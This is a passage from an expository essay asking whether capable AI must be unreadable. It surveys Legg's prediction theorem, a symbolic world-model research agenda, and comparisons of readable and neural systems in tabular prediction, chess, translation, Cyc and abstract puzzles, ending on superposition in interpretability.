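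The reply is plausible, but testing it directly would require an equally capable system built in another way. Networks also seem to add difficulties of their own. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025), Cole Wyeth recalls hearing the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describe large networks as "cursed". One source of difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents several concepts with the same units to save space. A unit might then respond to legal language, the colour green and a particular programming error, even though these are unrelated. *Interpretability isn't free* argues that separating such concepts without losing performance would require a larger model.

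If so, a network is unreadable partly because its knowledge is squeezed into too little space. That compression can't support the conclusion that every competent system will be unreadable "whatever it is made of", which requires the domain itself to be tangled.

### A theorem about powerful predictors

People who think the domain is to blame sometimes appeal to a mathematical result by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether a simple program could learn to predict a very wide range of sequences of 0s and 1s. The theorem uses three definitions:

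- The complexity of a sequence is its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that writes it out.
- A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and always returns a guess at the next bit.
- A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again.

Legg proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n bits, minus a constant that doesn't depend on n. The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

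For any given predictor, the proof constructs an infinite sequence of bits that the predictor gets wrong at every step. The first bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts before it is given any bits. Each later bit is the opposite of what it predicts when given all the earlier ones.

A predictor might guess 0 at the start and then repeat the last bit it saw. Choosing the opposite of each guess produces a sequence that it always gets wrong. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. Its next guess is 1, so the second bit is 0. The result is 101010…, which has a simple pattern. A predictor that copies the bit from two places back would learn this sequence. But if it also guesses 0 when it has nothing to copy, the same procedure produces 11001100…, which it always gets wrong.

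The program that writes the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few lines that reverse its guesses. If the predictor is L bits long, this program is L + c bits long, where c is the length of those lines. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of complexity L + c or less. A predictor that learns everything up to complexity n can fail only on sequences more complex than n, so L + c must be greater than n. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help, because the program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that bit.

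Wyeth applies the theorem to language models. The algorithm that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but people mostly care about the model after training, when it can pick up new patterns from the text it is given. The learner is then the language model with all its weights, which is very complicated. Wyeth suspects that a short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise.

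### The gap between long and unreadable

The theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity, and predicting our world may not require that ability. Legg points out that a very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if it starts with a billion random bits. So the complexity of the world alone doesn't show that a predictor of it must be complex.

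Legg also shows that the sequences that require long predictors are practically impossible to compute. A single predictor of fixed, modest length can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the bits seen so far. If events in our world can be computed quickly enough, the theorem sets no interesting minimum length for a program that learns to predict them.

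Such a predictor would be too slow to use, since after 50 bits it could need about 5 × 10^30 steps to make its next guess. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that take computing time into account. A system that must answer within seconds can't search through all possible programs, so it may have to store what a slower one could work out. This is a good reason to believe that competence requires storing many regularities, but the theorem doesn't show how many our world requires.

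Length and unreadability also come apart, as Legg's own construction of a nearly optimal predictor shows. The predictor contains one number, h, which counts the programs up to n bits long that go on producing output forever. To predict the next bit after seeing k bits, it does the following:

1. It runs all programs up to n bits long in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits.
2. It looks for outputs whose first k bits match the sequence so far.
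3. If more than one matches, it chooses the output whose program comes first in a fixed order, and guesses that output's next bit.

Once k is large enough, only the h programs that never stop can have produced that much output, so the program that generates the sequence must be one of them. The predictor is only slightly longer than n bits, and nearly all of those bits encode h. For n = 1,000,000, h would have roughly 300,000 decimal digits. No description of h can be much shorter, because the predictor would then be shorter than the theorem allows.

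Anyone with some training can follow these steps, and h has an exact meaning. Yet a person who understood all this still could not tell what the predictor would guess next without running it. A telephone directory contains a great deal of incompressible information, and anyone can use it. Legg's theorem is about how much information a predictor contains, but readability depends on how that information is arranged.

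Legg also shows that, once n passes a certain size, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. He estimates that size to be on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of the formal system used for the proof. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of a predictor that, by the first theorem, has no short description. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the limit applies to proving that a predictor can learn every sequence in an enormous class, and a bank or hospital would be satisfied with much less, such as knowing why a system gave a particular answer.

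### The case that the world divides into simple steps

Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, challenges the fourth premise most directly. *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes to build a powerful model of the world in a symbolic language that people can read. Reading it would be hard, like understanding a vast computer program while learning new physics from a textbook, but people know how to do that kind of work.

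Ruthenis argues that human understanding proves rich domains can have readable representations. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand biology, economies and large programs by breaking each subject into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. A biologist, for example, can think about organs without tracking every cell. Each step is simple for someone who has taken the earlier ones. Ruthenis infers that the world itself divides into such parts, because the method wouldn't work otherwise.

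The idea has a mathematical form in research on natural abstractions. The central claim is that a system's low-level parts are independent of each other once one knows its high-level state, and that this state is the information many of the parts share.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a town has 20 gardens, each wet with probability 0.9 if it has rained and 0.1 if it hasn't. Finding one garden wet raises the probability that another is wet from 0.5 to 0.82. But once it is known that it rained, that probability is 0.9 whatever the first garden looks like, so the gardens no longer carry information about each other. Rain is the high-level state, and it is easy to infer from the gardens, since four wet ones out of five make the odds of rain 729 to 1.

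A table of every combination of wet and dry for the 20 gardens would need 1,048,575 separate probabilities. A model that includes rain needs only 41, one for the chance of rain and two for each garden. This model is also readable, because a person can check each garden's two numbers without thinking about the other 19.

In these terms, the fourth premise is that no manageable set of high-level facts makes the remaining details of vision or language independent. Ruthenis expects that such a set exists and hopes to find it by compression. The shortest complete description of a large body of data would not repeat any information, so shared information would have to go into higher-level variables, such as rain in the garden model. To keep the result readable, the program that searches for it would measure length in a language people know, such as Python.

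The best description might use concepts that no human has thought of. Ruthenis answers that the program would then have to define those concepts in Python, which would make it longer. The shortest definitions should be chains of simple steps from familiar concepts to new ones, which a person could follow. A neural network would be a long definition because its description has to list every weight separately.

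Ruthenis attributes the poor record of symbolic learning to the difficulty of searching through discrete structures, not to the structures themselves. The proposed process may use any method, including neural networks, as long as its output is symbolic.

The agenda is still mostly a plan. It splits the work into three problems:

- Learning a high-level concept from the low-level things that make it up. Ruthenis describes the theory as well developed.
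- Recognising a known concept when it turns up in different data, as when the same person appears in another part of an image. Ruthenis has an informal idea of how to do this but no mathematical formulation.
- Sorting raw data into samples that a program can learn concepts from. Work on this has barely begun.

Nobody has yet produced a model of a rich domain in this way.

### Whether human understanding is a fair example

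The existence proof depends on what people can read in their own minds. *Limits to Legibility* compares human reasoning with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, which anyone who knows the game can follow as a series of board positions. It also uses a neural network to judge how promising each position is, drawing on a huge number of past games in a way that is extremely difficult to explain. A person could therefore follow part of AlphaGo's reasoning, but not the most important part. People also combine steps they can write down with feelings they can't analyse.

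This is Polanyi's point again, and it seriously weakens the existence proof. A person who recognises Anna at the door has a named concept of her and can use it to reason that Anna must have left work early. We can read the name, but not the process that produced it from the light from Anna's face. Human minds may show that the upper levels of a world model can be symbolic, while the lower levels remain as hard to read as any neural network.

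Ruthenis anticipates the objection in a footnote. Parts of a human world model may be open only to intuition, but an external model that people understood as well as their own would be "symbolic enough". Ruthenis also expects the final result to be understandable at every level. A commenter on the agenda suggested that the model needn't be symbolic inside. People can see immediately that a large box won't fit into a smaller one, without proving anything about volumes. A dense internal representation might therefore be enough, provided some other system could translate it for people. Ruthenis replied that one could then keep asking for explanations of the explanations until everything was symbolic. But each translation would have to be faithful, and it is especially hard to tell whether a fluent account of an intuition is true or only plausible.

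Large simulators are a different sort of existence proof. The game engine and film-rendering software that came up in the debate over Wentworth's post produce rich, realistic images from readable code. The code calculates how light travels and how objects move, which shows that the step from a scene to a picture has a readable description. Vision has to work from the picture back to the scene, and many different scenes can produce almost the same picture. Much of what makes the images rich is also stored outside the readable code. An animated cat's shape and fur texture, for example, come from data files. So the simulators support Ruthenis on optics and mechanics but leave the harder cases open.

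### Replies about length, compression and relevance

Another commenter cited Legg's theorem against the agenda, arguing that a model can't be both very powerful and easy to interpret, even if research on natural abstractions succeeds. Ruthenis answered that a complex object can still be divided into parts. Wikipedia contains far more information than anyone can hold in mind, but readers can use it by going to the article they want and ignoring the rest.

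This is enough to answer the theorem, for the reasons that Legg's own predictor illustrates, but not the fourth premise. Wikipedia contains only what people have managed to put into words, so it can hardly provide an example of knowledge that resists being put into words. Its article on cats, for example, won't enable a computer to recognise a cat.

Wyeth's remark about noise raises a harder problem for a plan based on compression. The shortest possible description has no pattern left to compress, so it looks random. Readable text is full of material that a perfect compressor would remove, such as long variable names, worked examples and reminders of earlier points. Ruthenis expects some of this trouble, comparing it to contests to write the shortest code, and hopes that practical adjustments will deal with it. They might, since a shortest description could still have separate parts that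 someone could expand into readable form. But compression favors any trick that saves a few bits, including using one piece of code for two unrelated jobs, which would bring back something very like superposition.

The discussion also covered the premise that a system must carry all the regularities. One commenter observed that there is no end of things to know about the world, such as how the wrinkles in a wool shirt depend on the sheep's diet. The commenter concluded that a good world model needs an agent with goals, because only goals can determine which facts are worth having. Ruthenis replied that people could choose data about the subject they wanted to understand, and that human world models are lazy, meaning they form ideas only when needed. Few people have thought about a triangular light bulb, but anyone can combine "triangular" and "light bulb" when they need the idea.

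If most knowledge works like this, a competent system could store a manageable number of concepts and build the rest as needed. But the light bulb is a favourable example because its meaning follows from its parts, and much of language can't be worked out that way. A "red herring" needn't be red or a fish, and English speakers say "strong tea" but not "powerful tea". A system has to store such facts individually, which helps explain why the grammar of English is so long.

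A researcher who works on program induction, the automatic construction of programs from examples, doubted that the agenda had a new method. The researcher argued that its success would require a revolution in the field, where people have used neural networks and hierarchical concepts for years. Ruthenis answered that problems often look impossible from one field and turn out easier in another, as fast travel did when engineers built cars instead of breeding faster horses. The researcher still saw the goal as "a distant point on a nearly blank map". The researcher's objection is a good reason to doubt that the plan will work soon, but it has no bearing on whether a readable representation exists.

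### The premise that carries the dispute

Ruthenis and the critics both accept that the world contains far more regularities than anyone can hold in mind, and Ruthenis relies on the limits of human memory as much as the critics do. They differ somewhat over how much a system must store and how much it can work out when needed. But even a system that stored everything would be readable if its knowledge came in parts that people could understand separately. The argument therefore depends on whether the fourth premise is true.

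None of the evidence for that premise comes close to a proof. Experts may be unable to state their rules only because introspection is limited, and hand-written systems may have failed only because people are slow to find the right concepts. Legg's theorem is about length, not readability. Human understanding and readable simulators are evidence against the premise, since they show that some parts of rich domains can be broken into readable pieces, but both rely on other parts that nobody has managed to read.

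The premise also combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. A domain might divide into parts that people can name, such as faces, words and intentions, while the contents of each part remain unreadable. A trace could then show that a camera system detected a pedestrian, concluded that the road was not clear, and stopped the car. An investigator could follow every step except the recognition of the pedestrian, and would have to test that step by its error rate. The investigator could then find out whether a car braked for the right reason, but not why one failed to detect a pedestrian.

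One readable system that matched a neural network at vision or language would refute the strong form of the premise. Failed attempts to build one cannot prove the premise, but each serious attempt that falls short makes it more believable, especially if the people involved had plenty of time, money and expert knowledge.

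## What happened where both kinds of system were built

Engineers have built readable systems and neural networks for many of the same tasks. Readable models often perform almost as well as the best alternative on tables of records, while networks are far ahead in translation and abstract puzzles. Chess is a useful case in between, because its rules are simple and completely known.

### Tables of records

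Banks, hospitals and courts keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. The columns already have names, so a readable model starts with many of the concepts it needs. The accuracy lost by requiring a readable model is the gap between the best model of any kind and the best readable one, when both are trained on the same rows and scored on the same test.

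Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this cost is always there. The main example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS for this, which needs more than 130 facts about the person. An algorithm called CORELS produced a much shorter model from records in Broward County, Florida:

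- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest sum of the share of wrong predictions and a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute by proving that it could skip most of the alternatives.

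The list and COMPAS make similar numbers of each kind of error. Clerks are also less likely to make a data-entry mistake with the list. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. Anyone who objects to considering a person's sex can see that the list's first rule does so.

But COMPAS is a formula designed by experts, not a neural network, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. So the example shows that a few rules can match a long secret formula. Rudin's evidence about more complex methods comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Engineers who could read the models then found mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm.

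### The asthma error

A readable model can also reveal a dangerous mistake that its test score doesn't show. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

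A program that learned rules from the same records concluded that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide who needed care would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and couldn't tell what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

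Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model has a graph for each fact about a patient, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and a few more graphs for pairs of facts. It adds up the values from these graphs to make its prediction. On 14,199 patients it reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees).

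The graphs showed the asthma error and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor could delete or redraw the asthma graph without changing the others. A network's shared weights make this kind of correction difficult. However, somebody still had to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognise that the graph was misleading.

### Why noisy data favour simple models

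Cynthia Rudin and Lesia Semenova explain why simple models do so well on many tables of data. Their explanation starts from noise, meaning that the recorded facts don't settle the outcome. If 30% of loan applicants with identical records fail to repay, a model given only those records can't do better than to approve them all and be right 70% of the time, however many weights it has. Chance also makes models harder to compare. On 1,000 test cases, the measured accuracy of a model that is truly 70% accurate is typically off by about 1.4 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a model that is 71% accurate.

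Semenova and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. A very flexible model then fits accidents in its sample and does worse on new cases. This pushes the analyst towards a simpler family of models, in which a larger share do about equally well.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large enough set of good models must include one from a simpler class. The main assumption is that simple functions can closely approximate the complex ones. For instance, a wiggly curve usually has a smoother curve near it, and if every curve near the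 wiggly one predicts well, the smoother one does too.

The same reasoning suggests why vision and language are different. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. With little noise, added complexity keeps improving performance, and there may be no large set of equally good models in which to look for a simple one. A simple model could still exist in such domains, but the theory gives no reason to expect one.

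Rudin writes that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and that they can't do so. Recent results cast doubt on that claim.

### The newest comparisons

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a continuing contest between methods that learn from tables. They checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, and a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets for each one it loses. Boosted trees add up hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They were still strong in 2025, but the best neural networks had caught up.

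By late 2026, a newer type of network, the tabular foundation model, held all of the top ten places. Such a model is trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, then takes the rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing answers without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rates 99 entries and places the foundation model Kumo-Tabular first at 1,957. The boosted-tree program LightGBM reaches 1,411 at its best, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds sums of graphs like Caruana's, reaches 1,254, and linear models reach 988. These ratings imply that EBM would lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%.

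However, Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, regardless of the margin. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports average accuracy. On 38 of TabArena's datasets, the foundation model TabICLv2 averaged 88.0%, the boosted-tree program CatBoost 86.6%, and EBM 86.5%. On a collection of 181 other datasets, the figures were 83.0%, 79.9% and 77.9%, respectively. All the methods had at most 1,600 rows to learn from, and foundation models are strongest on small datasets.

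The accuracy gap is larger when the answer is a number, such as a price, than when it is a category. Across 119 such numerical tasks, EBM's typical error was 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

Choosing a readable model therefore does reduce accuracy, although often only slightly. A bank that made 100,000 decisions with a model 1.5 percentage points less accurate would make 1,500 more mistakes. Whether the readable model is still the better choice depends on how many errors like the asthma one the bank's staff would find by reading it, which no benchmark measures.

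How much accuracy a readable model gives up also depends on what counts as readable. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counts the parts that a reviewer would have to inspect. On 24 real datasets, EBM nearly matched LightGBM, with an AUC of 0.908 against 0.909, but its graphs contained an average of 2,278 separate values. RuleFit, which adds up short weighted rules, scored 0.900 with only 133 parts. These counts are only a rough guide to the work of auditing a model, since a rule with four conditions takes longer to check than one value on a graph.

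Krishnamoorthy also describes a common weakness of readable methods. To stay short, many discard any column that predicts little by itself. Two medical measurements might predict a patient's risk well together even if neither predicts it alone, which is a mild version of the parity problem. Krishnamoorthy's own program scores columns in pairs before discarding any, but does worse when three or more must be combined.

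Choosing a readable method also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, EBM and a method that searches for short equations were usually best. For predicting categories, there was no consistent ranking, and no measured property of a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best. Methods that search for the smallest model took much longer to train.

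Eisenberg and colleagues' own method gives up some readability to recover most of the accuracy. For each new case, the network TabICLv2 picks 400 similar past cases. The method then uses them to adjust a weighted sum, which makes the prediction. This scored 87.7% on the 38 TabArena datasets, 0.3 points below the network. Each fact's contribution to the sum is exact, so a bank could say how much an applicant's debt counted. It couldn't say why the network picked those 400 past applicants as similar, although that choice helped determine the weight given to debt.

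### Chess

Chess has no noise and no missing facts, and its rules fit on a page. The chess program Stockfish searches a tree of possible moves and scores each position where it stops. Until 2020, hand-written code calculated this score from features chess players talk about, such as material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. A user could print a table of what each feature contributed. Volunteers had improved the code for years, keeping a change only if it did well in thousands of test games.

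In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs are about 41,000 yes-or-no facts for each side, such as "the king is on this square and there is an enemy rook on that one". A move changes only a few of them, so the program can adjust the sums in the network's first layer instead of recalculating them. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor during a search.

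The network made Stockfish about 80 to 100 Elo points stronger, even though the program examined fewer positions per second. A player with that advantage should take 61% to 64% of the points. For a while the developers kept the old evaluation code for lopsided positions, where speed matters more than precision. In 2023 they removed this code, which made up about a quarter of the program and was worth roughly 2 Elo.

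This comparison is unusually clean because the hand-written and neural evaluations ran inside the same search on the same hardware. The network first learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching with the hand-written code it would replace. Later versions learned from the games of another neural program, Leela Chess Zero.

The result suggests that even a domain with simple, exact rules can resist readable description. Chess has a perfect, readable evaluation, in which a position is winning if some move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. But no computer could finish applying this definition from the opening. A program with seconds to move has to use an approximation, and the best one known is stored in the weights of a neural network.

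As with AlphaGo, a player can follow Stockfish's search but can't see why the position at the end of a line of moves gets its score. Stockfish's example doesn't rule out a readable evaluation that is equally good. Researchers have taught grandmasters some ideas from inside a chess network, which suggests that part of what such networks compute can be put into human terms.

### Translation

Machine translation began with rules. In a 1954 demonstration, Georgetown University and IBM translated more than sixty Russian sentences with six rules of grammar and a vocabulary of 250 words. Later systems such as Systran had large dictionaries and thousands of rules. They analysed the grammar of a sentence, converted it into the structure of the target language, and chose the words. A developer who found a bad translation could look for the rule or dictionary entry responsible.

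In the 2000s many developers turned to phrase tables. A program went through millions of translated sentences, counted how often phrases corresponded, and stored each pair with a probability. Google replaced Systran with such a system in 2007. A phrase table is huge, but a person can read any entry in it and see which entries produced a given translation. Google began to replace phrase tables with neural networks in 2016.

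Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. On a standard test of English news translated into German, a good phrase-based system scored 20.7. Google's network scored 24.6 in 2016, and the first transformer scored 28.4 in 2017. Google also asked bilingual raters to score translations from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, phrase-based translations averaged 4.89, the network's 5.43 and human translators' 5.50. From Chinese to English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64.

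These scores compare networks with phrase tables, not with grammatical rules. Rule-based systems are harder to rank, partly because BLEU underrates them. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in 2006 that people rated the translations of Systran, a rule-based system, much more highly than its BLEU score suggested. In a 2017 study of sentences designed to test points of grammar, Burchardt and colleagues found that a commercial translator improved greatly when it switched from phrases to a network, and that its good translations sometimes resembled those of a rule-based system. The network may have learned some of the regularities that linguists had written down, along with many that they hadn't.

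When phrase tables replaced rules in machine translation, systems began to draw their knowledge from counts over translated text instead of from rules written by people. The later move from phrase tables to neural networks is better evidence about representation, because it changed how systems stored what they learned. A phrase table stores "the dog barked" and "the dogs barked" as unrelated entries, so learning one doesn't help with the other. A network represents phrases as vectors, which let what it learns about one phrase carry over to similar ones.

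### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat started Cyc, the largest attempt to write common sense down, at a research consortium in Texas in 1984. Wolfram writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that the consortium hired scores of people for a project expected to take a few thousand person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion.

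Many of the assertions are too obvious for an encyclopedia. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives two examples: an apple falls if you let go of it, and nobody can throw one into space.

Besides its specialised reasoners, Cyc has two ways of keeping inference fast. It stores knowledge in two forms, a logical language for people to write in and data structures that suit particular reasoners. It also divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories. For example, Dracula is a vampire in one context, while vampires don't exist in another. The inference engine can ignore contexts irrelevant to a question, so it has less to search and encounters fewer contradictions.

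In 2016 the company Lucid tried to bring Cyc to market. It worked with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for medical studies. A doctor could type a request in English and get a list of patients, with a chain of reasons for each. In work for financial firms, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an old chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. An investigator could immediately see the evidence behind the suspicion and how weak it was. But MIT Technology Review's account of this work comes largely from the company and gives no error rates.

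Outsiders have hardly been able to test Cyc. Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram Language, asked for access several times and never got it. Lenat eventually admitted he was worried that Wolfram would think Cyc was bogus. In 2019 Lenat offered to work with Wolfram on Winograd sentence pairs, which test common sense with questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Nothing came of the offer. The same year, Sakaguchi and colleagues reported in *WinoGrande* that a neural language model had scored 90.1% on the standard set of these questions.

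Opinions of Cyc differ even among people who admire it. In a tribute after Lenat's death in 2023, Marcus called it neither a success nor a failure. He described it as awesome in scope but unwieldy, and said its secrecy was the biggest problem for researchers. The AI researcher Ken Forbus, whom Marcus quotes, credits Cyc with the first demonstration that symbolic methods can capture a significant part of common sense, and his own group has used Cyc's representations for decades. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was still in business when Marcus wrote. Wolfram suspects that language models could now produce many of the statements that Cyc's staff wrote, and takes the models' success as a sign that common sense doesn't need deep structured logic.

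Wolfram doesn't conclude that symbolic systems in general have failed. His own question-answering program, Wolfram|Alpha, is also symbolic, but it uses equations, tables and algorithms where Cyc used logic. Cyc could state that Mars is a planet in the solar system, whereas Wolfram|Alpha could calculate where Mars would be on a given night. It could do this because astronomers had already found the right equations, but nobody has found equations for when people smile.

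Cyc had time, money and experts, so its results should count as evidence about readable representations. It didn't produce a system that can hold a general conversation, as neural language models can. But without public tests, nobody can say how far short it fell, or whether it needed more assertions or a different kind of representation.

### Abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules into a program beforehand. The rules use only ideas that almost everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. When the test came out in March 2025, language models on their own scored 0%, while at least two people had solved each puzzle, according to the launch announcement quoted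 by Willison (2025).

In 2026, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver that contains no neural network, and described it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. For each puzzle, AlexNot searches for a short program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids. It evaluates each candidate program by its length and how many mistakes it makes.

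Suppose a puzzle has three examples, each with nine squares, and the hidden rule is to flip the grid from left to right. A program that lists all 27 squares of the answers makes no mistakes, but it is long and useless for a new grid. A program that copies the grid unchanged is very short but gets many squares wrong. "Flip left to right" is the best of the three because it is short and makes no mistakes.

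AlexNot finds such programs by evolution. It keeps the better candidates, changes them, and scores the results. Simple pattern detectors direct the search towards likely changes, so it doesn't have to try every change. It produces a set of weighted answers instead of a single guess, and a person can read every program behind them.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, the equivalent of 16 out of 120. It used 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035 per puzzle, or less than half a cent for the whole set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top three entries in the 2025 contest scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. But those entries were tested on private puzzles that their developers couldn't study, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

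Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, 7.5 points more than NVARC's winning score, though the two results may come from different puzzles. Such a gain is possible only if AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. Case and Danger reach the same conclusion and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

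Meanwhile, larger networks solved nearly all of the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. AlexNot shows that readable programs can very cheaply solve some puzzles that defeated every language model in early 2025, but not that they can solve most of them. Because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length, a search a thousand times larger might find programs only slightly longer. Other researchers have had language models write the programs, including for the interactive games of the next test, ARC-AGI-3.

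### How fair the comparisons are

| Task | More readable system | Less readable system | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a new arrest | CORELS rule list | COMPAS | Similar error rates |
| Deaths from pneumonia | Sum of graphs, 0.858 | Random forest, 0.846 | AUC |
| 24 tables, two categories | RuleFit, 0.900; EBM, 0.908 | LightGBM, 0.909 | AUC |
| 38 tables, categories | EBM, 86.5% | TabICLv2, 88.0% | Accuracy |
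| 119 tables, numbers | EBM, 0.60 | TabICLv2, 0.48 | Error relative to the spread of the answers; lower is better |
| Chess | Hand-written evaluation | Small network, 80 to 100 higher | Elo |
| English to German | Phrase table, 20.7 | Transformer, 28.4 | BLEU |
| Winograd sentences | Cyc, no public score | Language model, 90.1% | Accuracy |
| ARC-AGI-2 | AlexNot, 13.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% | Puzzles solved |

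Some of these comparisons isolate readability better than others. Stockfish's evaluations come closest to a controlled experiment. The tabular benchmarks give every method the same data, but some methods have had earlier training. Each of TabAbax's networks trained on about 35 million artificial tables before it was given a real one, while EBM starts from scratch each time. Some of the foundation models' lead may therefore come from pretraining that nobody has found a way to give to a readable model.

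Benchmarks also keep the data fixed, so they don't measure the advantage Rudin saw in New York. During a benchmark, nobody reads the EBM's graphs, finds a faulty column and tries again. A team that did this might improve the readable model enough to close some of the gap or overtake the network.

Two named authors made AlexNot with help from Claude, while its opponent comes from one of the richest AI companies in the world. Cyc spent its $200 million over four decades, or about $5 million a year. Its staff typed in knowledge by hand, while language models learn from trillions of words that people had already written for other purposes. The gaps in the table are widest where resources were most unequal, so some of the networks' apparent power comes from having more money and data.

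But the value of extra resources depends partly on the method. A company knows how to turn more computers and text into a better network, because gradient descent can use both. Cyc's managers could hire more people to write assertions, but each new assertion had to fit with millions of others, and nobody has shown how a billion dollars would raise AlexNot's 13% to 90%. Equal budgets would make the comparison fairer, but they would favour symbolic systems only if someone first found a way to use the money to improve them.

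## Getting a trace out of a trained network

Neural networks came out far ahead in translation and abstract puzzles, so people who want both that performance and a trace have to hope they can get the trace after training. Interpretability research tries to provide one by finding out what a trained network represents and computes internally. The bank's small network gives some encouragement, since turning it into a table of four sums showed why it treated high earners so strangely. But a large network would need far too many such sums, and its individual units often seem to respond to several unrelated things.

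### Three topics in two units

The usual explanation for such units is superposition, in which concepts share units to save space. The network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction, meaning a particular mix of activations across several units. Suppose two units have to record whether an article is about law, cookery or football, using these invented activations:

| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
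|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Cookery | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the network can test for a topic by multiplying the two activations by that topic's row, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. For a legal article, the total is 1 for law and −0.5 for the other two topics, so only law registers. For an article about a lawsuit over a recipe, the rows for law and cookery add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and both topics register at half strength. If an article covers all three topics, the activations cancel out and are the same as for an article about none of them.

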